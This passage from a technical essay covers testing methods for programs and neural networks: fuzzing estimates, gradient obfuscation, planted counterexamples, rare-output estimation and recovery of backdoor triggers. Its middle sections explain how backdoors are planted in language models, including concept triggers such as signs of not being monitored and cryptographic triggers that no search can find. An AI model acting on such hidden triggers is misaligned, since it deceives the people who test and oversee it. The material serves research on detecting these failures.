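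|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | 97.9% |

These estimates are more useful than the time since the last discovery, which AFL normally displays. After 12 hours, AFL had gone 18 minutes without a new path, but the estimated average wait for the next one was 96 seconds. After 24 hours, AFL had found a new path 31 seconds earlier, but the estimated average wait was 15 minutes.

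The estimated totals were less reliable. The figures at 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370 paths, and those at 24 hours imply about 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour total was therefore probably too high, and the 24-hour total was certainly too low.

AFL found no crash in libjpeg-turbo. Because a new crash would also be a new species, f₁/n is an approximate upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, call the chance of finding a new bug the residual risk, and the chance of finding anything new the discovery probability. A tester can stop when the estimated discovery probability falls below a chosen threshold.

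Adaptive bias affects these estimates too. Ten minutes into the run, Böhme's method predicted that AFL would cover 71.7% of the statements by minute 15. AFL covered 83.3%, because the guided search suddenly reached new code. Böhme and colleagues later developed estimators that account for this effect. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), earlier methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs in coverage-guided fuzzing.

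Even a perfect estimate would describe only the inputs the fuzzer is likely to generate. On guard C, AFL would soon have seen every ordinary path many times. With no singletons left, the two formulas would estimate that the chance of finding a new path and the number of missing paths are both zero. The first estimate is almost exactly right, but the second is wrong because the path to the error line exists.

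### When the gradient misleads the search

A gradient search can fail because the network is robust or because its gradient is useless. Confusing the two was common in early research on defences against small, deliberately chosen changes to pictures. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on making gradients less useful. They describe three ways in which this happens:

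- The gradient is missing or wrong. For example, rounding every pixel to one of a few brightness levels makes the output flat between levels, much like the flag in the rewritten guard A.
- The defence makes random choices during each run, so a direction that helps in one run may not help in the next.
- A very long calculation makes the gradient vanish or explode. If each of 100 steps halves it, only about 10⁻³⁰ of the original signal remains.

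All three have remedies. To get past rounding, a tester can run the network normally but calculate the gradient as if the rounding step left the value unchanged. This works because rounding changes each value only slightly. To deal with random choices, the tester can average the gradient over many runs. Using such methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

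They also listed five warning signs, such as random sampling finding errors that gradient search misses. Another is a search that fails even when it can change the picture without limit. Some errors must then be within reach, so something is wrong with the search. Later studies treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that this is a mistake because the five signs don't cover every case.

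### Counterexamples hidden on purpose

Even a correct gradient can lead everywhere except to the error. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to hide known counterexamples from gradient search:

1. Generate random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers and assign each a correct category. For ten of the inputs, also pick a nearby point that the network should get wrong.
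2. Train the network to give the wrong answer at these points, but only by a small margin. A large margin would create a slope that a search could follow.
3. At the same time, run gradient searches around every input and train the network to answer correctly wherever they lead. Keep using results from the last 300 rounds, so that fixing one place doesn't undo an earlier fix.
4. Attack the finished network with a much stronger search and discard every planted counterexample whose neighbourhood yields an error.

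The final search used 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, or five million gradient steps per input, followed by AutoAttack's combined attacks. It missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples.

The points that produce wrong answers occupy very small regions. In one network with 25 inputs, each allowed to change by up to 0.5, the average distance from a planted counterexample to a point with a correct answer was 0.00026. The largest cube of wrong answers around such a counterexample would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the permitted region, so random sampling would also have almost no chance of finding it.

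Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples in these networks to test verifiers, so any proof a verifier reports for them must be false. Without a planted counterexample, it is hard to know whether a proof is right when one verifier reports it and no other tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every task in a benchmark of vision transformers, and the organisers later found that these proofs were unsound.

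Three well-known verifiers failed the test. The 2023 version of Marabou produced 29 false proofs on three networks, and the cause is still unknown. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT produced false proofs on two networks that average neighbouring values. Both used the same library to calculate bounds, and it gave no warning that its method was valid only if the averaged blocks didn't overlap. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

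The yearly neural network verification competition now includes tasks of this kind. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), all of these tasks had a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 edition added a second type of network.

A failed gradient search is stronger evidence that no counterexample exists if such searches rarely miss one. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple's gradient search found 85% as many counterexamples as the winning tool. If the winner found them all and half of the tasks had one, a failed gradient search would lower the probability that a task has a counterexample from 50% to 13%. On the SoundnessBench networks, the search fails whether or not there is a counterexample, so its failure doesn't change the probability. A tester can measure the miss rate only where the right answers are known, and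 has to assume that the network under test is similar.

### Recovering planted triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that only a trigger switches on. Testers can measure how well trigger searches work by planting a backdoor themselves, because they then know what the search should find.

In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, teams received a language model and the texts that its hidden triggers produce, and had to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best methods scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the triggers. Choosing random sentences similar to known triggers did about as well. The teams could easily find other prompts that produced the same texts, but these prompts did not reveal which triggers had been planted.

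The contest's triggers were specific pieces of text. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) looked for triggers that are concepts, such as signs that nobody is monitoring the model. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply to prompts about fruit, prompts about both fruit and snow sports, or prompts that combine astrology with prophetic language. The backdoors worked on 91% to 96% of prompts with the trigger and on at most 1% of others.

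This search is for cases where the tester knows the reply but not the trigger. The tester uses gradients to find a change to the model's internal values, rather than to the prompt, that makes the model give the reply to harmless prompts. A separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks this change down into features with short descriptions, such as "astrological signs". The tester then writes prompts about the most prominent features and checks whether they produce the reply.

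The search recovered all three triggers. For the astrology model, the person searching knew only the reply. One of the replies, "I won't answer because I don't like fruit," hinted at its trigger, but the search still found the fruit trigger when it used only "I won't answer".

The method failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the search found internal changes that produced the warning but had no recognisable connection with peanuts. It had similar trouble getting from "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars in an ordinary model. As in the contest, there are many ways to produce a known reply, and a search can find one unrelated to the trigger. A tester who finds no suspicious concept this way has therefore learned little about whether a trigger exists.

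### A neural network that contains guard C

Cryptography gives a stronger reason for failure, because it applies to every practical search, including ones nobody has invented yet. The argument has four premises:

1. A neural network can compute any fixed logic circuit. If a and b are 0 or 1, the unit max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − a reverses a. These two operations are enough to build any circuit, including a hash function.
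2. The network can compare the hash of part of its input with a constant K and behave differently when they match. To plant such a backdoor, someone picks a secret y and sets K to hash(y).
3. Nobody can find an input that matches K in a practical amount of time, even with the complete code of the hash function. This is the usual assumption about good hash functions.
4. Anyone can build such a network from the hash function's code, and calculating its gradient takes only a small multiple of the time for one run.

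If a gradient search could find the trigger in a practical amount of time, anyone could break the hash function by building this network and running the search, which contradicts the third premise. So gradient search can't do this, even though the network has a gradient at nearly every point. The same reasoning rules out concolic testing, language models and any other practical search.

Even if a search can't find the trigger, an expert who examined the weights might notice the backdoor by recognising a hash circuit that had no reason to be there. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) built backdoors of this kind into transformers. They concede that someone with access to the weights may be able to detect the backdoors without being able to trigger them.

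*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to build a backdoor that is harder to notice. The first adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The key holder can slightly change any input so that it carries a valid signature and switches on the backdoor. Someone who can only run the model has no practical way to find a single input on which it differs from the original. The second hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data, but it works only for certain simple networks with random features.

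### Could such a lock arise by accident?

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic lock by itself. Training changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on the training data, and a half-built hash circuit doesn't reduce that error. The lack of a slope makes guard C hard to learn as well as hard to get past by searching.

Weaker obstacles to search can arise much more easily. Ordinary gradient training produced the SoundnessBench networks, although its goal was unusual. A trigger can also require several conditions at once, none of which has any effect alone.

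A capable model might not need a special circuit. If it can multiply large numbers, or run a program that does, it could in principle misbehave only when a prompt contains the two prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. Today's computers can easily check such factors but can't find them. Something would have to cause the model to follow such a rule, and a failed search can't show whether anything has.

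### Do the November 2026 lattice results change this?

Much recent cryptography relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by one of its models, that solves certain problems about lattices with extra structure much faster than expected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, concluded that the algorithm doesn't break the US standards for encryption and signatures, but expects the attack to improve.

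The published attack doesn't undermine any assumption these arguments need. Guard C doesn't depend on lattices, and neither does the signature-based backdoor, since a signature scheme can be built from hash functions alone. The second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues relies on problems about unstructured lattices. The attack would matter to someone who chose a signature scheme based on structured lattices.

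### Estimating a probability without finding an input

Guard C also shows that estimating how often an error happens can be easier than finding it. If we treat the hash as random, we can calculate that a random y has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching K. Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, use a similar example to motivate *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They ask how likely a model is to produce a given token when its input is drawn from a specified distribution, which is a precise rule for picking inputs at random.

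They tested four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight input distributions. For each distribution, they ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure the true probabilities of output tokens. They then selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each method about 65,536 runs. If that many random tests never produced a given token, the rule of three would only put its probability below about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

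Two of the methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects the estimate to compensate. For example, 20 fair random bits are all ones with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If a tester instead makes each bit a 1 with probability 0.9, all 20 are ones about 12% of the time. The tester then weights each success by (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 0.0000078, and 12% of that is again about one in a million. A few hundred runs are enough for a good estimate.

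For language models, both methods use the gradient to choose tokens that make the target output more likely. One adjusts each position separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which can work without finding any input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the target token's margin over the best other token, then estimates how much of the curve lies above zero. The second method splits the model's final internal values into two parts for each of the 65,536 runs. It combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial examples, and counts how many would produce the target.

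Converted into factors, the typical errors were:

| Method | One layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 13 times | 14 times |
| Bell curve | 11 times | 12 times |
| Recombined internal values | 7 times | 9 times |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4 times | 7 times |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 times | 5 times |

Importance sampling did best, but it can only give a useful estimate if it finds inputs that trigger the output. It would fail on guard C for the same reason as gradient search. Activation extrapolation might work there, but it needs a good model of how the internal values vary together. Recombining the two parts assumes that they are independent. They aren't quite independent, so extra runs improved the estimates only up to a point.

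The table also overstates how well the methods would work in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in real use. Among other things, this adjustment replaced estimates of zero with a small positive number.

### Breaking a rare event into steps

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them, so these zeros mean only that the search failed.

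Their own method, GA-AMLS, divides the rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Start with 2,000 samples of the model's final internal values.
2. Keep the 40% with the highest margin for the target token, and copy them until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that lowers the margin below the new threshold or makes the values too unlike those of normal inputs.
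4. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, where the target token wins. Multiply the shares that survived each round.

If each round multiplies the probability by 0.4, reaching 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds. On the two-layer model, each estimate took 408 seconds with this method, compared with 1.3 seconds for recombining internal values and 72 to 132 seconds for importance sampling.

On a measure that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS was clearly the best method on the one- and four-layer models and almost tied with recombination on the two-layer model. On a measure that penalises underestimates heavily, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate, which can be the better kind of error in a safety test.

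Neither method was precise. In repeated tests that included some of GA-AMLS's worst cases, the typical spread of errors ranged from a factor of 5 to over 1,000 for GA-AMLS, depending on the model and inputs, and from 4 to about 60 for recombination. Parulekar and Liu stress that the estimates aren't guaranteed limits. GA-AMLS relies on an approximate description of normal internal values, and some of the values it reaches may not correspond to any real text.

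*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) introduces RareTrap, which applies the same idea to complete replies and needs no access to the model's internals. RareTrap estimates how often random prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive replies. In each round, it keeps the 10% of prompts with the most extreme replies and generates variations of them. In one test on Qwen3-14B, a tenth of the prompts produced replies of at least 330 tokens. A tenth of the variations of those prompts reached 562 tokens, and 39% of the next round of variations reached the target of 20,000. The estimated share of random prompts that reach the target is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.39, or about 0.4%.

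RareTrap used 200 to 3,700 replies per estimate, and its estimates ranged from 100% down to about 0.02%. At about 0.02%, 3,700 plain random prompts would have produced the behaviour about once, too few for a reliable estimate. In the 0.4% case, 2,800 plain prompts would have produced it about 11 times, so RareTrap's advantage there is modest. In four comparisons with plain sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the expected range. Eshra and colleagues didn't check much smaller probabilities and claim no accuracy for them.

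### Why the input distribution matters

All of these estimates depend on both the model and how inputs are chosen. For example, restricting x to values below 1,000 makes guard A's error over four million times as likely without changing the program.

RareTrap shows how large this effect can be for language models. It builds 40-token prompts from random numbers and a second model's vocabulary, so changing the second model changes which prompts are likely. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated chance of an extremely long reply was 55% with the model's own vocabulary and 0.9% with Qwen3-0.6B's. Eshra and colleagues point out that neither figure measures how often real users would see such a reply. In Wu and Hilton's distributions, which GA-AMLS also used, each token is drawn independently, so the resulting inputs don't resemble ordinary requests either.

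An attacker doesn't pick inputs at random, and a model might behave differently once people start using it. Wu and Hilton therefore suggest using a distribution that gives every input at least a tiny chance. The estimate would then have to be extremely precise, because if every 20-token prompt for GPT-2 were equally likely, a single bad prompt would have a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. The smallest probabilities in these tests were around 10⁻⁹.
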